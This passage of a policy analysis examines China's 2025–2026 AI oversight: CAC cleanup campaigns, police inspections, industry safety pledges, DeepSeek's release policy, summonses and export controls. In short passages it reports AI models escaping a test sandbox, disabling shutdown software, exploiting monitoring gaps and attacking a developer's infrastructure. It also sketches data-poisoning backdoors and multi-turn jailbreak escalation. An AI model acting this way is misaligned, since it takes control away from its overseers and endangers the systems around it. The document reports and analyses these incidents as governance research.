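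In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, more than two a day. At that pace, officials probably can't give every model the weeks of expert attention that a search for dangerous capabilities may need. They could give it to the few frontier models, but they would first have to identify them.

### Four months in 2026

In February 2026, between the two campaigns, regulators announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a smaller drive against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026). The second full campaign began on 30 April and was due to last four months.

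The first phase of the 2026 campaign again focused on developers and platforms. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists unfiled models, weak security review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and poor labelling as targets. Data poisoning means planting corrupted examples in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the CAC has widened its focus since 2025 to include poisoning and security threats tied to digital humans and AI agents.

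The second phase covered misinformation, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and coordinated manipulation. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the campaign also targeted "digital swill", low-grade AI content with muddled logic or distorted cultural narratives.

| Result | 2025, phase one | 2026, phase one | 2026, phase two |
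|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Over 960,000 items | Over 6 million items | Over 5.61 million items |
| Accounts acted against | Nearly 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Products acted against | Over 3,500 AI products | Over 14,000 AI products | Over 2,400 websites, apps and similar services |
| Other removals | None reported | Over 1,300 AI goods and nine open-source datasets | None reported |

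The figures in the CAC's notice of 2 September almost certainly cover phase two alone, although some press accounts applied them to the whole campaign. Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) presented 5.61 million items as the total since the campaign began, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) also tied the figure to the campaign as a whole. But the CAC had already reported more than 6 million items for phase one, so a running total could not have been 5.61 million two months later. The notice also gives the figures directly after describing phase two, with the words "so far".

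The two phases would then total about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts. The CAC gave no combined total, and some accounts may appear in both counts.

The first phase of the 2026 campaign removed about six times as much content as the first phase of the 2025 campaign and dealt with four times as many AI products. More people were using AI by then, and the campaign had more targets, so the increase doesn't show that enforcement had become more effective.

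Provincial offices chose their own methods in the first phase, according to the CAC's notice of 6 July. Beijing combined self-inspections by platforms with regular patrols and technical screening. Jiangsu opened a channel for public complaints about five kinds of violation, including data poisoning. Guangdong used technical inspections, human review, site visits and summonses. Zhejiang ordered improvements, including frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that old problems have not come back.

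In the second phase, Zhejiang gave each of its main platforms separate compliance advice. Guangdong held what the CAC called a regular work meeting with its main platforms and pressed for corrections to several apps one by one. Yangcheng Pai described the meeting as a collective summons. The distinction may have made little difference to the companies attending, but the loose wording makes it hard to know how many AI companies officials summoned.

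### The demands compared with a frontier safety obligation

Some campaign demands, and some of the companies' responses, resemble parts of a frontier safety obligation.

| Part of the obligation | Closest demand or response | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Zhejiang's frequent regression tests | Tests for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Act on the results | MiniMax blocking malware requests; Zhipu checking long conversations | A result that would delay or stop a release |
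| Secure the model | DeepSeek screening its training data | Protection of the weights against theft |
| Report incidents | Complaint channels for the public | A duty on developers to report their own incidents |
| Show evidence | Filing, self-inspections and app store checks | Raw test results or an outside audit |

The demands about labels, fake accounts, impersonation and rewritten classics took up most of phase two, but they fit none of the five parts. Of the seven kinds of case the CAC publicised in September, six involved social media accounts. The seventh involved AI products whose chatbots produced sexual or other material harmful to minors. The CAC said that operators who refused to correct such products would face warnings, fines, removal or closure.

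Frequent regression tests like Zhejiang's would help with one weakness of filing, which is that developers don't repeat the full set of tests for every update. Zhejiang's tests seem to have focused on how well companies review content, but a developer used to running them could add a set of hacking tasks on the same schedule. Somebody would still have to supply the tasks and decide what score was too high.

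Public complaints are less useful for frontier hazards. A user can report an app that undresses people in photographs, but not a model that tried to copy itself on a developer's private servers. Only the developer's staff would know about that, and neither of the CAC's 2026 notices required them to tell anyone.

The removal of nine open-source datasets matters despite the small number because it is the closest these campaigns came to dealing with published weights. Datasets, like weights, are files that people can download and copy. The CAC didn't say what was wrong with the datasets or how many people already had them. Taking down the originals would have limited later downloads but left existing copies in place, as it would with published weights.

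### What MiniMax, DeepSeek and Zhipu reported

In its July notice, the CAC praised several companies for tightening their controls. Some measures were ordinary content moderation, such as Alibaba's keyword blocking and Huawei's app store checks on filing and labels. Those at MiniMax, DeepSeek and Zhipu came closer to frontier safety.

MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. This shows that a content campaign can produce a safeguard against a dangerous use. But the CAC published no figures on how dangerous the model is without the safeguard, or on how many malicious requests still get through.

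It's also not entirely clear whether the CAC or MiniMax decided on the filter. Sheehan said the CAC required it, but the CAC listed it among examples of platforms actively doing their duty. Both could be true, since a regulator may ask for something and later praise the company for doing it. The notice alone doesn't show that MiniMax acted because of pressure.

DeepSeek built anomaly detection into how it collects and prepares training data, to stop malicious samples from covertly manipulating its models. Suppose an attacker plants thousands of web pages that teach a coding model to insert a security flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase. The model could pass every ordinary test because testers wouldn't know the phrase. Screening the data is a model security measure, and one of the few chances to catch such an attack before training. It doesn't prevent theft of the finished weights, and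 it would do little about dangerous skills that a model learns from legitimate biology papers or code.

Zhipu built a multimodal review model that cross-checks difficult cases, including conversations in which the user's intention reverses over several turns. For example, a user might begin with innocent questions about laboratory safety and work towards instructions for growing a pathogen without sending any single message that looks alarming. A system that reads the whole conversation is more likely to detect this. Whether Zhipu's system would stop such a user depends on what the company trained it to look for, and most of the campaign's targets concerned content.

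The malware filter and the conversation checks protect only the developer's own service, since people who download an open-weight model can leave them out. The benefits of DeepSeek's data screening stay in the trained model wherever it runs.

### What the police found

Separately, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau had local police inspect AI companies' filed and registered models and services during 2026, under a ministry order on supervising network security. The bureau published its conclusions on 6 December, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported.

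The bureau found that most operators still put their protective resources into getting the model to "say fewer wrong things". They lacked verifiable controls over the model's output and over how data moved and was used. The bureau said the weaknesses in information security, network security and data security had this in common.

One would expect these results if companies had spent their money on what the CAC was checking. The inspections don't prove that the campaigns caused the imbalance, because filing also rewards polite answers. The bureau didn't say how many companies it inspected or name any. A finding about most of the operators behind more than a thousand services also may not describe the few at the frontier.

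The bureau's advice was closer to frontier safety than most of what the CAC had asked for. It warned that filing is an admission procedure and "not proof of security". A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model must therefore register and assess its own service. The bureau also criticized companies that buy security equipment they don't use or announce rules they don't follow. If a company can't prove it carried out a policy, inspectors may treat that policy as evidence of poor management.

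That last point would be a useful principle for frontier safety. Under it, even an impressive safety policy would give a developer less protection if there were no test logs to support it. The bureau also wanted companies to recognise the intent behind high-risk requests, check the purpose of sensitive questions, and fix basic security problems as part of the review before launch. These were only recommendations, however, and they contain no test for biological weapons or loss of control.

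The police also found these problems through inspections rather than a summons or a publicity drive. This supports the sceptics' view that finding a hidden weakness requires access and technical skill.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave Chinese regulators an early chance to respond publicly to a frontier hazard. The company presented the model in Shanghai in mid-July 2026, during the campaign's second phase, and released the weights.

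British and American government testers quickly examined Kimi K3's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, included a benchmark that measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. An official in Beijing could have found that gap reassuring.

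Two weeks later, the American research company Frontier Security reported a more worrying result. It said that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A sandbox is a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems during a test. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the publicly available model lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model". The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that neither Moonshot nor AISI immediately commented.

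After escaping, Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, whereas escaped models from American developers had hacked outside institutions. An escape may also reflect a badly built sandbox as much as the model. But when a system leaves the environment its testers put it in, that is an early, mild form of what people mean by loss of control.

Chinese officials had grounds for a summons. In May the CAC and other agencies had issued guidelines on AI agents. These require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour and, according to The Straits Times, name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Cybersecurity Law also allows a summons over a relatively significant security risk in a network.

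No Chinese regulator is known to have responded publicly to the escape. The CAC's September notice came out less than four weeks after the news and mentions neither Moonshot nor sandboxes. Later that month, Reuters described China's preparations for loss of control and cited the Kimi K3 escape, but reported no action against Moonshot.

This silence doesn't prove that officials did nothing. The CAC meets developers regularly, and most summonses leave no public record. Officials may have called Moonshot in the next day, or looked at the test and decided that it wasn't serious.

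Moonshot's later conduct is better evidence. It released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. AISI also reported a lack of refusals.

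If officials did speak to Moonshot in August, they did not prevent a model more capable at hacking from becoming available to everyone about three months later. They may have asked for something smaller, such as a gap between the October launch and the November release of the weights. That gap could have given Chinese organisations time to fix their systems, though companies also stagger releases for commercial reasons. The case is discouraging for anyone hoping that private pressure would stop developers from publishing dangerous weights.

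AISI's work also suggests that regulators can anticipate advances in the hacking ability of open-weight models. In July it estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in this ability, so Chinese officials can watch American models to know roughly when a downloadable model will be able to do the same. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability in the spring of 2026, around the time the CAC was preparing its campaign, but the campaign's stated targets did not include a model's own hacking ability.

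### Reach and speed

The campaigns reached the right companies. The July notice featured Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, and the September one featured ByteDance and Tencent. The campaigns also covered parts of AI development that the public never sees. The CAC asked companies about data poisoning, and DeepSeek had an answer, though users cannot tell whether it screens its training data. The sceptics are therefore wrong if they mean that campaigns can address only visible content.

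They have a better case on verification. The CAC could count 14,000 products, but it described DeepSeek's screening in a single clause, without any measurement. The police later found that most operators lacked verifiable controls. A campaign can apparently get a company to say it has taken a step within its training process without officials learning much about how well that step works.

The CAC reported the campaign's phase-one results 67 days after the launch. When news of Kimi K3's escape arrived, it already had staff assigned to AI, open complaint channels and contact with the leading developers. But the second phase was about harmful content, so a faster campaign would have removed the same posts and accounts sooner without addressing what the campaign left out.

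The CAC can change its list of targets without passing a law. It added data poisoning in 2026, and companies responded within about two months. It could add dangerous-capability tests in 2027, starting with hacking, where Chinese institutes already have some experience. Companies would probably respond quickly again, but officials would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

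## Whether pledges made at guided forums change what developers do

In December 2024, before the CAC ran its first AI campaign, most of China's leading developers signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which included a promise to test their models. Two years later DeepSeek, one of the signatories, published a policy under which it could hold back a dangerous model. The pledge may have slowly changed how DeepSeek behaves, or DeepSeek may have been willing to sign because it already planned to be careful.

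### What seventeen companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. Companies promise to put a leader in charge of safety, build a specialist team and define "realistic safety risk baselines". They also promise to have their experts red-team models before each release or update. The other parts cover training data, infrastructure, transparency and research.

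The testing promise is vague about frontier dangers. Companies agree to prioritize testing large models for general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and for performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The promise doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, so a developer could keep it by checking whether its model gives sound medical advice. The part on research comes closest to addressing loss of control, because companies promise there to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, along with bias and discrimination.

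Companies also promise to prepare for security incidents in their infrastructure and to report vulnerabilities, but the text gives no deadline and doesn't say who should receive the reports.

The 17 signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business. Huawei, the facial recognition company Megvii and two state telecoms groups also signed. Moonshot did not.

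Much of the Chinese text's wording resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Seoul signatories also agreed to set red lines and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. The Chinese text has no such promise, but it covers data security more fully and has a specific line on open-source releases. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to avoid appearing to overregulate AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

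Written red lines may not have helped much anyway. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

The Chinese pledge could still matter as a first draft of regulation. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups made recommendations and wrote an earlier self-discipline pledge. That work became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If officials used the 2024 text in the same way, the resulting rules would include a duty to red-team models, but officials would have to add provisions on catastrophic risks themselves.

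### The 2025 revision

The alliance's secretary-general presented a new version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, at an event hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). He also heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which led the work. In CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), companies promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent its abuse "in high-risk scenarios", which the text doesn't define.

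The revision barely changed the part on testing. It added a seventh part on international cooperation and dropped the line about "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The pledge therefore came slightly closer to covering weapons and cyberattacks, but moved further from covering loss of control.

Accounts differ on who signed the framework. James Zhang and colleagues count five new companies, while Elmgren and colleagues report that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. The framework lists no companies. A commenter on the Elmgren article objected that the new text was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed. The commenter also wrote that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first version, a claim that remains unconfirmed. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest.

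The academy promised to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and "test verification". Verification would be more useful than disclosure, because a company's account of its own work is hard to trust without it. The academy gave no timetable and didn't say what would happen to a company that failed.

CnAISDA is poorly placed to do the checking. It launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the academy. Some members test models, but the association does not.

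According to Elmgren and colleagues, the association's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten humanity. Five months later, the association hosted the launch of a pledge that contained no thresholds.

### The World Internet Conference's visits

In 2026 the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international body that the Chinese state founded, visited some of its member companies. They included Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and the security companies 360, QiAnXin and DBAPPSecurity, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In its findings, released around the beginning of June, the committee reported that the companies had controls covering everything from training to deployment and used internal safety evaluations, red teaming and content filtering.

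The visits look more like consultation than inspection. The committee visited its own members and planned to use what it learned to draft international measures of risk management. ChinaTechNews calls the visits a "sweeping inspection", but its article is unsigned and openly hostile to Chinese regulation, and it mentions no order, deadline or penalty.

Four of the six companies had signed the 2024 commitments, and the visits suggest that they were doing some of what they had promised. But the companies could choose what to show friendly visitors, and the article gives no test results. It also doesn't name DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot among the companies visited.

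### What companies publish

Anyone can check whether a company publishes its safety test results. SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese models and found that developers had published their own results by launch for only about 1% of them, which looks bad for the signatories.

However, the count doesn't show whether the pledge made a difference. It begins in 2021, so it mixes almost four years before the signing with less than two years after it. It also includes 857 models from nine companies, or about 95 each, so many are probably small models or variants that nobody would expect to have their own safety reports. A better test would count only flagship models, with separate totals for before and after December 2024.

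The signatories promised to disclose their "safety and security governance measures" and to inform the public about each model's abilities, limitations and risks, but they never promised to publish test scores. DeepSeek has published a guide to how its models work and how it trains them, in which it warned of abuse and of "hallucination", when a model invents facts, according to Chow in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. Such a guide arguably keeps the promise, but readers can't learn from it how well a model can hack.

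Companies may also have a political reason to keep results private. Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Beijing's caution drives companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If so, the officials who want developers to test may also be discouraging them from publishing the results.

A company may also sincerely mean something different by "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the CAC's filing standards as "worlds away" from what people at Anthropic mean by the word. A signatory that spends heavily on testing for forbidden political content can fairly claim that it tests for safety as its regulator understands it.

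There are recent signs of more serious testing. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tencent, a signatory, had the safety companies Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release. The commitments require testing before release but not by outsiders, so Tencent did more than it had promised.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is much more specific than anything in the commitments. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Evaluators look at what the model can do, how it tends to behave and whether the safeguards work. Liu notes that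 DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that is also inclined to.

DeepSeek's policy sets stricter conditions for publishing weights as models move up its three tiers, from L1 for the least capable to L3 for the most capable. An L1 model only needs to pass the usual assessments. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also analyse how close it comes to a red line, add safeguards and consider releasing it in stages. DeepSeek won't publish an L3 model's weights unless it can document that the remaining risk is well below the red line. If the risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability.

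L2 and L3 models also need approval from a new ethics committee before DeepSeek publishes the weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal, product and operations. It may invite outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews. That rule is sensible, but the committee includes people whose products it might delay.

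| | Commitments of 2024 and 2025 | DeepSeek's policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company tests for | General abilities and performance in fields such as medicine and law | Four kinds of catastrophic risk |
| Open weights | "Appropriate" safety measures | Tests without the online service's safeguards |
| Limit on release | A baseline that each company sets for itself | Red lines, and comparison with rival models |
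| Who approves a risky release | Not specified | The ethics committee |
| What the public learns | General information on risks and limitations | A statement with each model on the risks evaluated and the reasons for release |

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis for an L3 model. Outsiders will therefore learn the company's conclusion but may not be able to check its reasoning.

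Comparing models with their rivals is awkward because a model can stop needing approval when a competitor publishes a stronger one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

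DeepSeek can reasonably argue that its release adds little danger once people can download something stronger. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Moonshot has already raised the threshold for hacking a long way, so a DeepSeek model now needs the committee's approval on hacking grounds only if it is roughly as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

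### Why DeepSeek wrote it

About a week before the policy came out, DeepSeek received an outside assessment of its flagship model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance but could not change or block the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessors tested the model with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with an earlier version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI.

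In tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. When attackers adapted their prompts to bypass its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights can run the model without those guardrails. DeepSeek's rule about testing without safeguards directly addresses this problem.

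An October test had also given DeepSeek reason to worry. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Still, DeepSeek more likely commissioned the assessment and wrote the policy as parts of one plan, since a company is unlikely to design a 12-page policy and a committee in the week after a bad result.

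The assessment also shows that the policy would have changed little so far. Concordia AI judged V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested. That makes it an L1 model in each area under DeepSeek's definitions, so the company could have published the weights without asking the committee.

Foreign practice clearly influenced the content of DeepSeek's policy. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the most serious dangers of general-purpose AI, and DeepSeek's four areas closely match those in the EU's code of practice, except that DeepSeek leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. Some of the influence probably came through Chinese institutions, since ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liu compares the policy with recent steps by American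 developers. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January.

The evidence of official pressure is circumstantial. None of the press accounts mentions a summons or an order, and DeepSeek cites growing research on systemic risks. But the committee's name suggests a connection with the ethics review measures of April 2026, which require companies to set up such committees. The three tiers also resemble the approach to open-weight models that Cheung and Wang saw emerging in Beijing. In July, according to a Reuters report cited by ChinaTalk, regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that wants to keep publishing weights has good reason to show that it can control its own releases before the state imposes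 controls.

A binding rule, and the prospect of more, is therefore a more likely official influence on DeepSeek than the 2024 pledge. The pledge did include measures for open-source releases and a risk baseline, and DeepSeek has now specified both. But that overlap is the only link between the policy and the pledge, which came two years earlier.

### How to tell whether a pledge changed anything

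Careful companies are more likely to sign a safety pledge, so measuring its effect requires comparing how signatories' behavior changed after signing with how other companies' behavior changed over the same period. As a hypothetical example, suppose the share of flagship models with published tests for dangerous capabilities rose from 5% to 25% among signatories after December 2024, and from 5% to 20% among other developers. The signatories improved by 20 percentage points, but 15 of those would probably have come without the pledge, so it could account for at most about five. Someone with a list like SemiAnalysis's could work out the real figures, although so many leading developers signed that few remain for comparison.

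The contrast between MiniMax and Moonshot is weak evidence that the pledge changed what developers do. MiniMax signed in 2024 and later left dangerous capabilities out of the public version of M4. Moonshot didn't sign in 2024, and it published the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. This is consistent with the pledge having worked, but M4 had attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure during testing, which would have alarmed the company even if it had never signed. Moonshot may also have joined the pledge in 2025.

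An action that hurts a developer's business is better evidence that a pledge changed its behavior than a new document is, as the platforms' three-day pledges of 2021 showed. For DeepSeek, the test will be its first L2 or L3 model, especially if a rival is about to release something similar. If DeepSeek delays the weights or publishes a weaker version, and cites the committee's decision as the reason, the policy will have changed what it does. If the committee approves every model on schedule, outsiders won't know whether the models were safe or the committee was a formality.

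Officials could find out sooner by asking for records. They could compare test logs from before and after December 2024 to see whether a signatory started testing for new dangers or kept doing what it did before. They could also read the minutes of DeepSeek's committee to see whether it had ever refused a release or demanded changes. The academy could collect these records as part of the verification it promised.

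The policy would also give the CAC specific things to ask about at a summons. Officials could ask DeepSeek which tier it had put a model in, who approved the release and where the written analysis is. A company that had signed only the 2024 commitments never promised to have these answers, so officials couldn't ask it the same questions.

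## What the public and the firms can see, and how a firm can object

If officials asked DeepSeek those questions, the public might never hear about it. After a summons or campaign, Chinese regulators usually publish some company names, a broad description of the faults, and totals such as posts removed and accounts closed. They rarely publish the evidence, the exact demand, test results, or proof that a company fixed the problem. For example, the CAC praised MiniMax's malware filter without publishing any test results.

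Regulators document formal penalties much better than summonses. When the market regulator fined Alibaba in April 2021, it published a decision that set out the evidence, the legal reasoning and how it had calculated the fine. Three days later, it summoned 34 platforms and published a short account of the meeting. The Administrative Penalty Law, as revised that year, requires agencies to publish penalty decisions of some social significance, but this duty doesn't cover summonses because they aren't penalties.

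### A summons notice, sentence by sentence

On 31 July 2025 the CAC announced in a four-sentence notice that it had summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia doesn't face the same pressures as a Chinese model developer, but the case is a useful comparison because the CAC was asking about a technical danger that nobody could see from outside.

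| What the CAC wrote | What it left out |
|---|---|
| Serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light | Who found them, and how |
| US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry tracking functions | Whether the H20 had such a function |
| American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature | The experts' names, and any test of an H20 |
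| Under three laws, the CAC had summoned Nvidia that day to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material | The articles it relied on, the deadline, and what material would be enough |

Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device or program. The CAC is not known to have published what Nvidia submitted or whether it satisfied officials, so outsiders can't tell whether officials found a flaw, cleared the chip or did neither.

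The CAC did ask for proof, which is more than it publicly asked of AI developers in its 2026 campaign, but readers learned only that officials were suspicious. If the CAC summoned a developer over loss of control and published a similar notice, other developers wouldn't know which behaviour to look for in their own models. To be useful to them, the notice would have to name the model version, describe the kind of failure, and give a date by which the CAC would report whether the developer had fixed it.

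### Whether a company can challenge a summons

A Chinese company can formally contest an agency's action in two ways. It can apply for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision, or sue under the Administrative Litigation Law. Both work well enough for contesting a fine, but it's much less clear that either works for contesting an informal summons.

A summons is hard to challenge in court because courts review only certain kinds of official acts. In a 2018 interpretation of the litigation law, the Supreme People's Court excluded from review administrative guidance, preparatory steps toward a decision, and acts with no real effect on anyone's rights or obligations. An agency could argue that a summons falls into any of these categories. The market regulator officially called its 2021 meeting with the 34 platforms an "administrative guidance meeting", even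 though it threatened them with severe punishment.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about how to classify summonses. Some treat them as guidance, which a company is in principle free to ignore. Others look at what officials demanded, and treat a summons that imposes a duty as an order. The second view better fits the summons clauses in the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, because both clauses require the company to make corrections.

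Guiding Case No. 69 gives companies some help. In it, the Supreme People's Court endorsed the principle that a person can challenge a procedural step if it clearly affects their rights and they can't get a remedy by suing over a final decision. A man in Leshan, Sichuan, had died in a motorcycle accident whose cause the police could not establish. The local labour bureau suspended its decision on whether the death counted as a work injury, and the man's father sued over the suspension.

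A frontier developer could use that argument if officials told it to hold back a model and then never opened a penalty case. The delay would cost it money, and there would be no later decision to contest. A developer told only to "strengthen safety management" would have a weaker case. Either developer would need evidence of what officials demanded, which is hard to produce if officials made the demand orally and kept the only transcript.

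No major Chinese internet company is known to have overturned a summons in court. One reason is that challenges are slow. A reconsideration body normally has 60 days to decide, and a court has six months to give a first judgment. Suing doesn't normally suspend the agency's act, so a developer told to delay a release by a month would probably get its answer after the month was over. If a national ministry had issued the demand, the same ministry would handle the reconsideration.

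Companies also have to keep dealing with the regulator after they sue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawsuit has a 20% chance of saving a developer 100 million yuan, and a 10% chance of annoying officials enough that they delay its next launch, which would cost it 300 million yuan. Before legal fees, the expected gain is 20 million yuan and the expected loss is 30 million, so the developer would be better off complying or complaining privately.

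Chinese companies do resist the state in other ways. In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit scoring scheme. He considers pushing back against the government an ordinary part of a compliance manager's job. In the absence of lawsuits, though, companies' objections, and any concessions they win, mostly stay out of public view.

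### The dispute over foreign access to top models

In 2026 the public learned through a leak that the government and AI companies had discussed how far to restrict foreigners' access to China's best models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July carried by The Straits Times, cited three unnamed people who said that officials had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, over the previous month.

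The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. Two of the people said participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models. One of them said officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Neither the two agencies nor the three companies replied to Reuters.

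Nobody quoted in the report described these meetings as summonses, and they may have been consultations. Without an agenda or a record, though, an outsider couldn't tell whether officials were asking for the companies' opinions or telling them what to do.

Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the measures could become part of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. People in the industry had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, but the public couldn't read those warnings or see how officials answered them.

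On 16 October the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Anyone could comment by email, fax or letter until 15 November. For the first time, people who had not been in the meetings could read a proposed text and object to it.

They could also argue about numbers. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists the draft's thresholds for large models, as a state-media account described them:

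- training that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

A developer can work out which side of the first two lines its model falls on. The third is harder to judge because it depends on who ranks the models and which tests they use.

In answers to reporters reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said the draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. The ministry was worried that malicious actors could use such technology against critical infrastructure.

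However, open-source releases of restricted AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry said would let a company export almost as soon as it reports the export. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. It seems unclear whether the ban on malicious-code technology covers a general-purpose model that can write good malware. If it doesn't, the developer might be able to publish the weights under an automatic licence. Because the draft is published, readers can spot this problem and write to the ministry about it, which they couldn't do with a private understanding between officials and three companies.

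A published list still doesn't show how officials decide individual cases. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the catalogue's previous version, notes that the list doesn't explain how officials review restricted exports. Other laws and regulations cover that process.

### Did the meetings lead to the draft?

They may have. The commerce ministry was responsible for both, and the subject was similar. The ministry said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, but didn't name them or give dates. Stan reports that two lawyers who took part in consultations said some of the AI controls had changed after an earlier draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

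But the draft also covers solar panels and biotechnology, and the ministry described it as part of the routine revision of a list it has adjusted since 2001. The draft does not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so most foreign users of Chinese AI services would notice no change. Officials might have drafted the AI section before the reported meetings, changed it because of them, or consulted the companies separately. A dated copy of the earlier draft would help to establish which happened.

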